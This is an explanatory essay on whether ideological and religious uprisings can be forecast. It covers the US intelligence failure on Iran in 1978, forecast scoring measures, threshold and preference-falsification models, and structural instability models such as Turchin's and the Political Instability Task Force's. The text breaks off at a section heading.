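# How predictable are ideological and religious movements, and could AI forecast them?

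## What it means to predict a movement

A political or religious movement is a large number of people who take up or act on a shared cause, with or without a formal organisation. Examples include the crowds that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, a campaign for civil rights, and the spread of a new church. Governments, scholars and intelligence agencies have long tried to predict such movements, using expert judgement, statistical models of country risk, forecasting tournaments and, most recently, AI systems that estimate the probability of future events. The results are mixed, and people disagree about whether they could be much better, partly because they disagree about what counts as a prediction.

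Iran in 1978 is the standard example of a bad forecast. In August of that year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation", as Lim recounts in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had good prospects of staying in power for another ten years. A draft national estimate from August, which the government abandoned, was titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985", according to the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran in Senior Review Panel Report*. The shah left the country in mid-January 1979. Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, returned from exile two weeks later.

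### Several questions in one

Predicting a movement can mean predicting whether a mass movement will arise, in which country, when, how large it will grow, whether it will win, or what its members will believe. A forecaster can get one of these right and another badly wrong, so "they failed to predict the revolution" could mean several different failures.

US intelligence on Iran erred more about how large the opposition would become and who would lead it than about whether discontent existed. An intelligence summary of 29 January 1978 said the shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to the congressional inquiry in the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*. CIA director Stansfield Turner, quoted by the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh, later said the agency had not forecast that a 78-year-old exile would unite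 the separate forces in one national revolution.

Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the shah, knew that a movement existed, but he misjudged whether it would win outright, and how soon. In October 1978 he urged Khomeini to accept the shah's offer of parliamentary elections the following summer and to work towards executive power step by step, as Kurzman (2004) describes in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*. After the movement won, outsiders still had to predict what would become of the new regime. For months after the shah's departure, US officials tended to expect that it would either come to terms with Washington or collapse, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

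These questions also differ in how easily anyone can check the answer. Whether an uprising of a given size starts in a given country by a given date is a yes-or-no question. Questions about belief are much harder, because a forecaster can assign probabilities only to the possibilities they think of, and Lim notes that few people in 1978 expected revolutionaries to be religious conservatives.

Even a yes-or-no forecast needs a rule for what counts as an event. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, describes one of the best-known country models, built for a CIA-funded task force. The events it forecasts include civil wars, genocides and sudden losses of democracy or central authority, but not peaceful transitions to democracy, such as several of Eastern Europe's exits from communism. A model could therefore forecast those events very well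 and still not help predict much of the political change of 1989.

Forecasts also differ in their horizon, the time between the forecast and the event, and skill at one horizon is weak evidence of skill at another. Over days to months, the useful evidence is news of events such as calls to protest, strikes, arrests, or a funeral that turns into a march. Over one to five years, conditions that change more slowly, such as the type of regime, matter more. Goldstone and colleagues forecast two years ahead, and found their model slightly better at one year and somewhat worse at four. Over decades, the question is usually how the size of a religion or public belief will change, and births, deaths and conversions account for much of the change.

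A forecast without a time horizon is almost impossible to score. For decades, pollsters asked West Germans whether they expected a united Germany "in the foreseeable future". In 1989, 6% answered "absolutely" and 17% "probably", according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. Reunification came in October 1990. Whether the 10% who answered "absolutely" in 1951 were right depends on whether 39 years counts as the foreseeable future.

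### How to score a forecast

The base rate is how often a given kind of event happens in comparable cases. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), which gives a base rate of 1.9%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a country should start with a 1.9% chance of an episode in a given year.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 possible uprisings. If about five occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if fifteen occur, the forecasts were too low. But a forecaster who gives every country the base rate every year will also be well calibrated, even though those forecasts don't show which countries are more likely to have an uprising.

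AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model tells cases apart. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives a risk score of 30 to the one country that has an uprising, and scores of 5, 10, 20 and 40 to four countries that stay quiet, the uprising country outranks three of the four and the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC and very inaccurate probabilities.

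The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of an uprising scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the uprising happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score can mislead when events are rare. If 1% of cases have an uprising, a forecaster who gives every case 0% scores 0.01, which is far better than 0.25 but requires no knowledge of the individual cases.

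These numbers mean little unless they come from an out-of-sample test, one on cases that nobody used to build the model. For example, someone could look at the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya and propose that North African countries have uprisings once a ruler has held power for more than twenty years. That rule fits 2011 perfectly because it was based on 2011, so only other years can show whether it is any good. Real tests often fail to separate the two sets of cases completely. When Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on 1995 to 2004, they correctly used only earlier data to estimate its weights for each forecast, but they had already picked its four variables after seeing data from most of that decade.

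### Why a good model gives mostly false alarms

If each of 160 countries has a 1% chance of an uprising in a given year, an average of 1.6 countries will have one each year. A model that is right about 80% of the countries that will have an uprising, and 80% of those that won't, would correctly predict about 1.3 of those 1.6 uprisings. It would also wrongly predict uprisings in 20% of the other 158.4 countries, or nearly 32.

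| | Uprising | No uprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.28 | 31.68 | 32.96 |
| Not flagged | 0.32 | 126.72 | 127.04 |
| Total | 1.6 | 158.4 | 160 |

So the model flags about 33 countries, about 1.3 of them have an uprising, and a warning is right about 4% of the time.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any warning, the odds of an uprising are 1 to 99. The model flags 80% of countries heading for an uprising and 20% of quiet ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 99. For its warnings to be right half the time, a model that still caught 80% of uprisings would have to leave more than 99% of quiet countries unflagged.

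The model still has some use, since a flagged country runs about fifteen times the risk of an unflagged one. If a country stayed on the list for ten years at the same yearly risk, its chance of at least one uprising would be about a third. Whether a 4% risk justifies acting depends on how drastic the action is. It is more than enough to justify assigning another analyst to a country (the CIA's assessment centre had four people working full time on Iran, by Lim's account), but far too low to justify evacuating an embassy.

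The example also shows how much the choice of score matters. The model's AUC is 0.80, which sounds respectable. If it gives flagged countries their true probability of 3.9% and the rest theirs of 0.25%, its Brier score is 0.0097, barely better than the 0.0099 from giving every country 1%. It classifies 80% of countries correctly, while never flagging any country would be right about 99% of the time. Depending on the score, one can truthfully call the model good, nearly worthless, or worse than doing nothing, and people on different sides of the debate do choose their scores this way.

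Real models perform similarly. In the 1995 to 2004 test, Goldstone and colleagues predicted 18 of 21 onsets but flagged 251 country-years to do so, which means about 7% of the warnings were correct. Unarmed uprisings may be harder to predict. Chenoweth and Ulfelder had mixed results when they tried to forecast those of 2011 and 2012 (*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, 2015).

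### Why the record misleads

Most movements fail, and failed movements leave few records. A sect that broke up after two years has no archive, and a march that drew forty people may not have made the newspaper. Datasets exclude still more movements. One widely used list of resistance campaigns includes only those that drew at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and publicly sought a fundamental change in who rules or how.

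This survivorship bias can make almost any trait seem to produce success. Suppose that, of 1,000 new sects, 710 have a magnetic leader and ten grow large, all of them with magnetic leaders. A historian who studies only those ten will find a magnetic leader every time. But a forecaster looking at a new sect with such a leader should put its chance of growing large at 10 in 710, or 1.4%, only slightly above the 1% for all sects.

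Hindsight can also make movements seem more predictable than they were. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. The economist Timur Kuran took up the problem for revolutions in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that uprisings that are easy to explain in retrospect may have surprised everyone at the time. Kurzman notes that after 1979 some of the shah's advisers claimed to have foreseen the revolution and warned him. He calls explanation "retroactive prediction", a claim that anyone who had known of certain causes beforehand would have expected the event. The historian Nikki Keddie, whom he cites, thinks an event can be explained even if nobody could have predicted it. She argues that scientists with enough information could trace a hurricane back to its calmer beginnings without being able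 to forecast it far ahead.

In hindsight, the January summary about the shah's Islamic opponents looks like an obvious clue, but it may not have been one at the time. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) tested the common belief that there are always signs before a failure. They used language-processing software to search US State Department cables from the 1970s for unusual messages and for shifts in overall reporting before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. These messages and shifts were not consistently more common in the run-up to the two events than in earlier, uneventful years.

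Two cases cannot settle the matter, and cables record only what diplomats heard. In Iran they heard little because, according to Lim, US intelligence contacts stayed largely within the shah's court. Still, the comparison with quiet years, which most post-mortems omit, is the right one to make, because a sign that also appears when nothing happens can lead to false alarms.

### Four views of what is possible

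Kuran argues that revolutions will keep surprising the world because people under social pressure misrepresent their preferences in public. This preference falsification hides how many people would join a revolt, so nobody, including the future rebels, can tell how close one is.

Structural models base their forecasts on slow-moving conditions such as regime type, wealth or age structure. Their builders argue that the risk of a breakdown can be predictable even when its timing is not. Some kinds of country break down far more often than others, and a model can rank countries by risk years ahead.

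Researchers who study how behaviour spreads look at movements that already exist. They expect to predict which small movements will become large by looking at their early growth and the pattern of contacts through which they spread.

Supporters of the last view trust forecasters with a good record, whether people or AI systems, to combine the available evidence into a probability. They require these probabilities to be well calibrated and more informative than the base rate, but they do not need a full theory of movements.

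## Why movements surprise even their participants

Kuran's claim that revolutions will continue to surprise people builds on an older point about crowds, which holds even when nobody has anything to hide. People often decide whether to join something by looking at how many others already have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's "threshold" as the number or share of others they need to see taking part before they join. In a riot, this is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the risks. The risks fall as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

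### One person in a hundred

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot alone (threshold 0), another will join once one person is rioting (threshold 1), another needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds have 99 members in common, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. Yet newspapers would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

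The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r(t) has joined at time t, then the share at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. A forecaster therefore needs to know the whole distribution of thresholds, because a gap anywhere can stop the process. The average says little.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25 and varied how spread out it was. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100.

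Whether a riot starts also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose that thresholds in a city run evenly from 0% to 99% and that each crowd is a random 100 of its residents. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to come second. So about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. One city could have a riot while another with the same distribution of attitudes stayed calm, and no difference between the two cities would explain why.

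Still, this kind of chance allows some forecasting. Granovetter notes that if each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 10% risk and a city with ten has a 65% risk. He offered this as a possible reason why American cities with larger black populations had more riots in the 1960s. A forecaster could say which city was more likely to have a riot, even though nobody could say which gathering would turn violent.

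Quiet may also be easier to predict than upheaval. Granovetter's collaborators simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did. The crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, who would all have rioted without this extra weight, most often had only one rioter. The crowd with no one at threshold 1 rarely had more than five or ten.

### Preferences that nobody can see

Kuran added that, while rioters are visible, people under a repressive government have good reason to hide what they think. He set out the model in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published in April 1989, months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell.

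Each person has a private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the position they take openly. The public preference depends on what they gain by siding with a camp and on the psychological discomfort of pretending. The gains, such as friendship, jobs or freedom from punishment, are larger when the camp has more supporters. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the government, since one person's choice hardly affects that.

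In symbols, let x be a private preference from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people expected to side openly with the opposition. A person sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F (no longer Granovetter's distribution) is the social reward for siding with the opposition, f is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. The more someone dislikes the government, the smaller the opposition they need to see before they speak up. So Kuran gets thresholds like Granovetter's, but derives them from private opinion and social pressure.

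How many people join the opposition depends on how large they expect it to be. In one of Kuran's examples, the expected and actual sizes match at 0%, 20% and 100% of the population. If people expect an opposition of less than 20%, fewer join than they expected, and it shrinks to nothing. If they expect more than 20%, more join than they expected, and it grows until everyone has joined. The tipping point is therefore 20%, but while everyone expects 0%, everyone supports the government in public. The country then looks exactly like one with no tipping point, both to outsiders and to its own dissidents, because each dissident knows only their own mind and perhaps those of family and close friends.

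Kuran defines a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible swing minus the size of the push needed to start it. In the example, that is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Another country that also has no visible opposition, but where the tipping point is 50% and the opposition would end up with 80%, has a potential of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The model also explains why hardship can be a poor guide to when a revolution will happen. In another example, a fifth of the population is completely opposed to the government, but nobody speaks out because nobody expects others to join them. Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between discontent and collective violence. A revolution starts when people's expectations of each other change, or when the penalties for dissent do, and the cause can be trivial. On one day in February 1917,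 the streets of Petrograd held queues prompted by rumours of a food shortage, 20,000 locked-out workers, hundreds of bored off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march, and the monarchy fell within days.

### Who was surprised, and how we know

Some of Kuran's best evidence is what people wrote and said before the outcome was known. Before 1789 Louis XVI regarded the middle class, later the backbone of the revolution, as his strongest base of support. Early in 1917 Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his generation would die before the revolution reached Russia. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador cabled home: "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." In the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates that the shah would put out the fire. As late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the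 following April.

In February and March 1990, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected the 1989 revolution. Kuran had the question added to the survey and used the result in *Now out of Never*. Most respondents said the revolution had surprised them, and the true share was probably higher, since people tend to remember having foreseen whatever happened.

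This is strong evidence that well-informed people with a great deal to lose can fail to foresee a revolution, but weaker evidence that revolutions are generally surprising, because Kuran chose cases that had surprised people. He says so openly, and compares his approach to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. He accepts that other upheavals, such as those that follow long civil wars, develop gradually.

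The evidence that people were hiding their views is weaker. For Iran, much of it comes from accounts given after the revolution. Politically prominent Iranians rushed to join the shah's new party four years before he fell, and many later said they had resented it. But Kuran himself points out that after the revolution, anyone who had served the old government had a strong reason to say they had done so out of fear. If the model is right, a successful revolution lets people who secretly opposed the government say so and gives everyone else a motive to claim the same, so it is hard to tell who is telling the truth.

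A related complaint is that the theory can explain any outcome. After an uprising, one can say that hidden discontent was high, and after a quiet decade, that it wasn't high enough. A forecaster would have to measure hidden preferences beforehand to rule anything out.

### People who do not know what they will do

Kurzman thinks that measuring people's preferences would not have helped, at least in Iran, because those preferences hadn't formed yet. In early September 1978 Bazargan, a liberal opponent of the shah, still wanted a constitutional monarchy and said he didn't believe religious scholars could run a government. The following month he sided with Khomeini. A man in Tehran said his wife, whose biggest problem a year earlier had been the clothes sent to her from London, had become an Islamist activist. A leftist woman came away from a march of millions convinced that Islam was a great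 religion.

These stories don't show which of the two explanations is right. Bazargan's earlier moderation was public, so it might have been prudence. The husband was better placed to know his wife's real opinions, but his account appeared in February 1979, when showing enthusiasm for the revolution had become the safe choice. Kuran also accepts that leaders can change what people privately want, and he credits Khomeini with doing it brilliantly.

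Kuran and Kurzman disagree more sharply about what got people onto the streets. Kuran attributes much of the protest to the shah's easing of repression under pressure from US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. Kurzman finds few signs that Iranians protested because they thought the state had weakened. The shah cracked down again in November 1977, and people still feared his forces until the end. They watched each other instead. A cement worker near Isfahan recalled speaking up only after becoming "certain that the people were not for the shah". That fits Kuran's model well, even if his account of the trigger is wrong.

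Kurzman's best argument is that it would have been meaningless to ask Iranians in 1977 what they would do if the whole country rose up, because the answer depended on leaders, relatives and rumours they couldn't yet imagine. In principle, a pollster could ask people whether they support a protest, how big it would have to be for them to join, and whether they expect it to get that big. Kurzman says he could answer sensibly about an ordinary march on Washington, but not about a revolution, even though he studies revolutions for a living.

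The philosopher Karl Popper had argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. To predict a new doctrine in full, a forecaster would have to think of it first. This seems right about ideas that don't exist yet, and it limits what anyone can say about the beliefs of a religion that will begin in fifty years. It has much less force against a forecast that some uprising will occur in a given country within five years, which requires no knowledge of the uprising's slogans. Popper accepted that many other social predictions were possible. His argument also doesn't excuse the mistakes about Iran, because Khomeini had set out his theory of clerical rule in lectures in 1970.

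### Could better data reveal the tipping point?

Kuran was once fairly hopeful about measurement. At the end of the 1989 paper he wrote that work at the Allensbach Institute might soon make it possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He added that publishing the result could start a revolution, or prevent one by prompting the government to act.

Some dictatorships polled their citizens and kept the results secret. *Now out of Never* records that every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". So the revolutions of 1989 may have been surprising partly because existing polling data was kept secret.

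A list experiment can help when people distrust a pollster's promise of anonymity. The pollster gives half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "the president should go". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% agree with the fifth, yet no individual has admitted it. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The method can therefore distinguish a hated government from a popular one, but it can't detect a gap of one person in Granovetter's crowd.

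Private messages and search histories could show daily changes that a yearly survey would miss. But people who fear surveillance censor themselves online too, and someone who searches for news of a protest may not intend to go.

Even perfect knowledge of private opinion would not be enough to predict a movement, because the models also require people's thresholds for joining. These depend on the situation, so the same person may have one threshold for a strike and another for a riot. People's expectations also matter, even when they are wrong. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concluded from surveys conducted in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of success. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann called the survey data inadequate, and recollections after a victory are weak evidence. But if Opp is right, a forecaster in 1989 would have needed to know both what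 East Germans wanted and how they misjudged their chances.

Thresholds are easier to study where people make the same choice openly and repeatedly. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her. He used 18 of the villages to find which personal characteristics went with high or low thresholds, then used those characteristics to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. It did far better when they explained more than half, and many of its predictions were then close to 100% accurate.

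That result is encouraging, but it overstates how well adoption could have been predicted in advance, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption began. The case of would-be revolutionaries is harder still, because there are not 18 earlier revolutions in similar villages to learn from.

### When chance makes crowds more predictable

Granovetter's people behave like machines. Someone with a threshold of 25% never moves at 24% and always moves at 25%. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, asked what happens if people are a little erratic. They gave each person a probability of taking part at each step,

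p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a lower m means more erratic behaviour. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 25% has about a 0.7% chance of acting at any given step when nobody else is. People can also drop out again.

This randomness made large crowds easier to predict when thresholds averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 12.2, right at Granovetter's jump. Without it, a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100 reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, but with it, all of them reached full participation within about 25 steps. Occasionally someone joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap at which the crowd would otherwise have stuck. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten steps, while groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as they were without the randomness.

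This weakens the most famous example in the field, because a single missing person is much less likely to stop a large movement if the others sometimes act out of character. It also answers part of Kurzman's argument, since a crowd may be predictable even when its members can't predict their own behaviour.

But Macy and Evtushenko found that the randomness also makes some outcomes harder to predict. Groups with too few natural instigators reliably fail if people's thresholds are rigid. If people are erratic, somebody occasionally starts anyway and others follow, so some of these groups succeed. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this "spontaneous instigation" may explain surprises such as the Arab uprisings of 2011. In their simulations, erratic behaviour never ruined a movement that would otherwise have succeeded. Unexpected failures would therefore be more likely to come from the mix of people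 in the crowd, and unexpected successes from someone acting out of character.

This may not apply well to a dictatorship, because everyone in the simulation can see how many others are taking part, nobody arrests the early joiners, and each person's lapses are independent of everyone else's. In real life, a rumour can make thousands of people misjudge the situation in the same direction at once. The simulation's steps also have no fixed length in days, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that a movement will eventually succeed may still not know when.

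Individual thresholds are almost impossible to observe, so other researchers have tried to do without them. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) divides a population into people who will certainly act, people who might, and people who never will. Those who might act all follow the same rule based only on their own contacts, such as joining once more than 20% of them have. This is a form of complex contagion, in which one active contact is often not enough to persuade someone. Because people have different contacts, they still join at very different stages of the movement, which produces a wide spread of thresholds.

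In one set of simulations, 56% of the population was willing in principle to act. Under the 20% rule, a core of about 5% certain activists was enough to bring in nearly everyone who was willing. Under a 50% rule, the movement never spread beyond its core, whatever the core's size. Wiedermann and colleagues argue that the size of the committed core and the number of potential supporters can be observed in the real world. A forecaster could measure these far more easily than everyone's threshold, but would still have to guess the rule, and near the tipping point a small error in the core's size would reverse the forecast.

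### What the argument leaves open

Under some conditions in all these models, small errors don't matter. If nearly everyone likes the government, no incident will set off a revolt, and a forecast of calm is safe. The models therefore imply that some countries are more prone to revolt than others, and Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, grants that observers can identify countries at higher risk. The economist Daron Acemoglu took a similar position during the Arab uprisings, telling The Moscow Times (2011) that tipping points are unpredictable by nature, but that a country's latent potential for rebellion has some predictive power once a critical period has begun.

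In *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate during the same uprisings, Kuran argued that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences. By this theory, movements in open societies should be easier to predict. Some would probably still come as a surprise, because Granovetter's crowds are hard to predict even though their members hide nothing.

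It is harder to settle from theory how much a country's visible conditions reveal about whether a revolution is coming. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that anti-government feeling is widespread. The model has two possible outcomes. In one, a revolution may happen, and structural conditions affect how many people are likely to mobilise. In the other, a revolution certainly won't happen. A forecaster with excellent data on those conditions would still need to know which of the two a country was in. The sociologist Randall Collins was more confident, and used the Soviet collapse to defend large-scale prediction in the same 1995 journal issue as Kuran's paper.

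## Can social structure show where uprisings will come?

In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* held a symposium on whether social scientists can foresee political upheavals. Kuran expected them to keep being surprised. Collins, who studies how states rise and fall over centuries, thought they could predict upheavals with the right theory and accurate data, and offered his own forecast of Soviet decline as an example. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, doubted that revolutions follow any common law. He thought each one combines smaller processes, such as a split among the elite or the spread of a protest, in its own way.

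Collins and Kuran disagreed less than this suggests. Kuran wrote about the moment when people stop hiding what they think, and Collins wrote about how weak a government has become by then.

### Collins and the Soviet Union

Collins wrote his forecast around 1980 and published it in a book in 1986, according to *re: collapse*, Sanderson's 1995 post to a scholars' mailing list. He began with general principles about which states gain or lose territory. The blogger Ian Welsh summarises two of them: states tend to expand if they have more resources than their rivals, counting those of allies, or if they are on the edge of a region and so have enemies on fewer sides. Collins added that a state can expand too far and take on commitments it can't sustain.

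Russia had the advantage of growing from the edge of Europe, but the Soviet Union had lost it by the late Cold War. Welsh explains that the country was now in a central position, with fewer resources than the West and more borders to defend, especially after China became hostile. *On collapse of USSR*, a later post to the same list, summarizes the last step in the argument, which is that an overextended government that loses foreign wars also loses authority over its own people. Collins thought the United States could have gone the same way after Vietnam if its economy had been weaker.

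He was right about the direction, when specialists on the Soviet Union reportedly thought he was crazy. *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, lists him among the few scholars who came close to predicting how the conflict would end. But his principles apply over decades, so they couldn't have been used to predict that the end would come in 1991 rather than 2010. They also explain little about the crowds of 1989, or why the Soviet government let its allies go with almost no resistance.

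Sanderson thought the forecast might have been lucky, and wasn't convinced that Collins had the right explanation. It is hard to rule out luck with a single case, especially since people had been predicting the fall of the Soviet government since 1917. A better test would list every state that looked overextended in 1980 and count how many broke down by a fixed date. It would also need a rule, written beforehand, for how strong an economy has to be to save an overextended state. Otherwise the theory can explain both the Soviet collapse and American survival without having predicted either.

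### Hungry workers, ambitious graduates and indebted states

Collins looked mainly at pressure from abroad, while Jack Goldstone, later the lead author of the four-variable model, looked at pressure from population growth. Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) examines why states as different as England, France, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China broke down after long periods of growth.

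He argues that when a population grows faster than its food supply, prices rise faster than wages, so ordinary people become poorer and more of them move to towns. Some landowners and merchants profit from the higher prices, and their sons compete for official posts, whose number hardly grows. Meanwhile the state has to pay more for its armies, while many of its taxes stay fixed in money that buys less each year. A government can usually survive one of these problems, but it is in much more danger when the treasury is empty, the elite is divided and many people are ready to follow either side.

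Peter Turchin, who moved into history from population biology, adapted the theory to modern countries. He calculates a political stress index by multiplying three quantities:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) rises as wages fall behind the size of the economy, and as more of the population is urban and in its twenties. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) rises as more people compete for each elite position, and as elite incomes fall behind. State fiscal distress (SFD) is government debt as a share of national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index multiplies these three terms, so doubling all of them makes it eight times as high, and a solvent, trusted government keeps it low even if workers are angry.

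In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin warned that the United States could reach a peak of instability around 2020. He pointed to stagnant wages, growing inequality, a surplus of young people with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He also noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested that another peak was due.

Ten years later, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in *PLOS ONE*. Using an archive of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. The United States then had the largest protests in its recent history in the summer of 2020, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021.

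Turchin deserves credit for publishing a forecast ten years ahead that named a country and an approximate date, which few forecasts of political upheaval do.

Still, critics have good reasons to discount it. Turchin gave no probability and no threshold for what would count as instability, so a milder decade might also have counted as a success. Three peaks are very little evidence for a fifty-year cycle, especially since there was no comparable peak around 1820. The quantities in the index are also hard to measure. Nobody keeps a register of people who want elite jobs, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as the number of law graduates or millionaires, and different substitutes can give different trends. Event archives depend heavily on newspapers, so changes in coverage can be mistaken for changes in unrest.

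Protest also increased in many parts of the world during the 2010s. If it rose for a shared reason, such as smartphones or the after-effects of the 2008 financial crisis, Turchin could have been right about the United States for the wrong reason. The retrospective can't rule this out, because protest rose in every country it examined. A test would need a set of countries chosen in 2010 for their low stress scores, to see whether they stayed calmer.

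### Four variables and a two-year lead

The Political Instability Task Force, the CIA-funded group behind the model of Goldstone and colleagues, worked on the narrower problem of predicting which stable countries would become unstable two years later. It had enough cases to count its mistakes.

The team borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each of 117 onsets, they randomly chose three countries from the same region that stayed stable around that time. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared it with three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, using data on all four from 1967. Matching by region and year prevents a model from scoring well just by predicting more conflict in Africa than in Europe. They repeated this with two more random sets of stable countries, and the results barely changed.

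Four of the dozens of candidate variables were enough: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and official discrimination against a minority. The table shows their effects on the odds of an onset.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
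| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbours | Armed conflict in fewer | 22.0 |
| Infant mortality higher than in 75% of countries | Higher than in 25% | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 |

A "partial democracy with factionalism" elects its leader, but uncompromising blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Goldstone and colleagues give Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples. The multipliers are very uncertain, and the one for factionalism could plausibly be from 13.5 to 101.

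The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases. An earlier set of variables, which the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin had designed to explain civil wars, correctly classified about 71% of each on nearly the same data. Inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant to the four variables, and neural networks did not do substantially better than a simple regression. This surprised the team, which had expected to need one or more complicated models.

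The importance of factionalism is open to question, though. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders consider low-level violence when they rate factionalism, so the model may be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of protest and violence, which did not significantly change the effect of regime type. This is a good reply to Vreeland, but coders who know that a country later collapsed may still be more willing to describe its earlier politics as polarised.

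Autocracies look safer than partial democracies partly because of how the dataset defines instability. One of the main events it counts is a fall of at least six points on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A full autocracy has little or no room to fall that far, and the dataset doesn't count a peaceful move towards democracy as instability. This matters for anyone interested in popular uprisings, because many of the most famous ones were against autocrats.

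In the test on 1995 to 2004, 14 of the 21 onsets occurred in the tenth of country-years with the highest scores. That tenth contains about 125 country-years, so the risk was roughly 11% a year. If the risk stayed at 11%, a country would have a 44% chance of an onset within five years and a 69% chance within ten. In a separate analysis, Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The close match suggests that the model is good at identifying fragile countries but adds very little information about which year they will break down.

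### Uprisings without weapons

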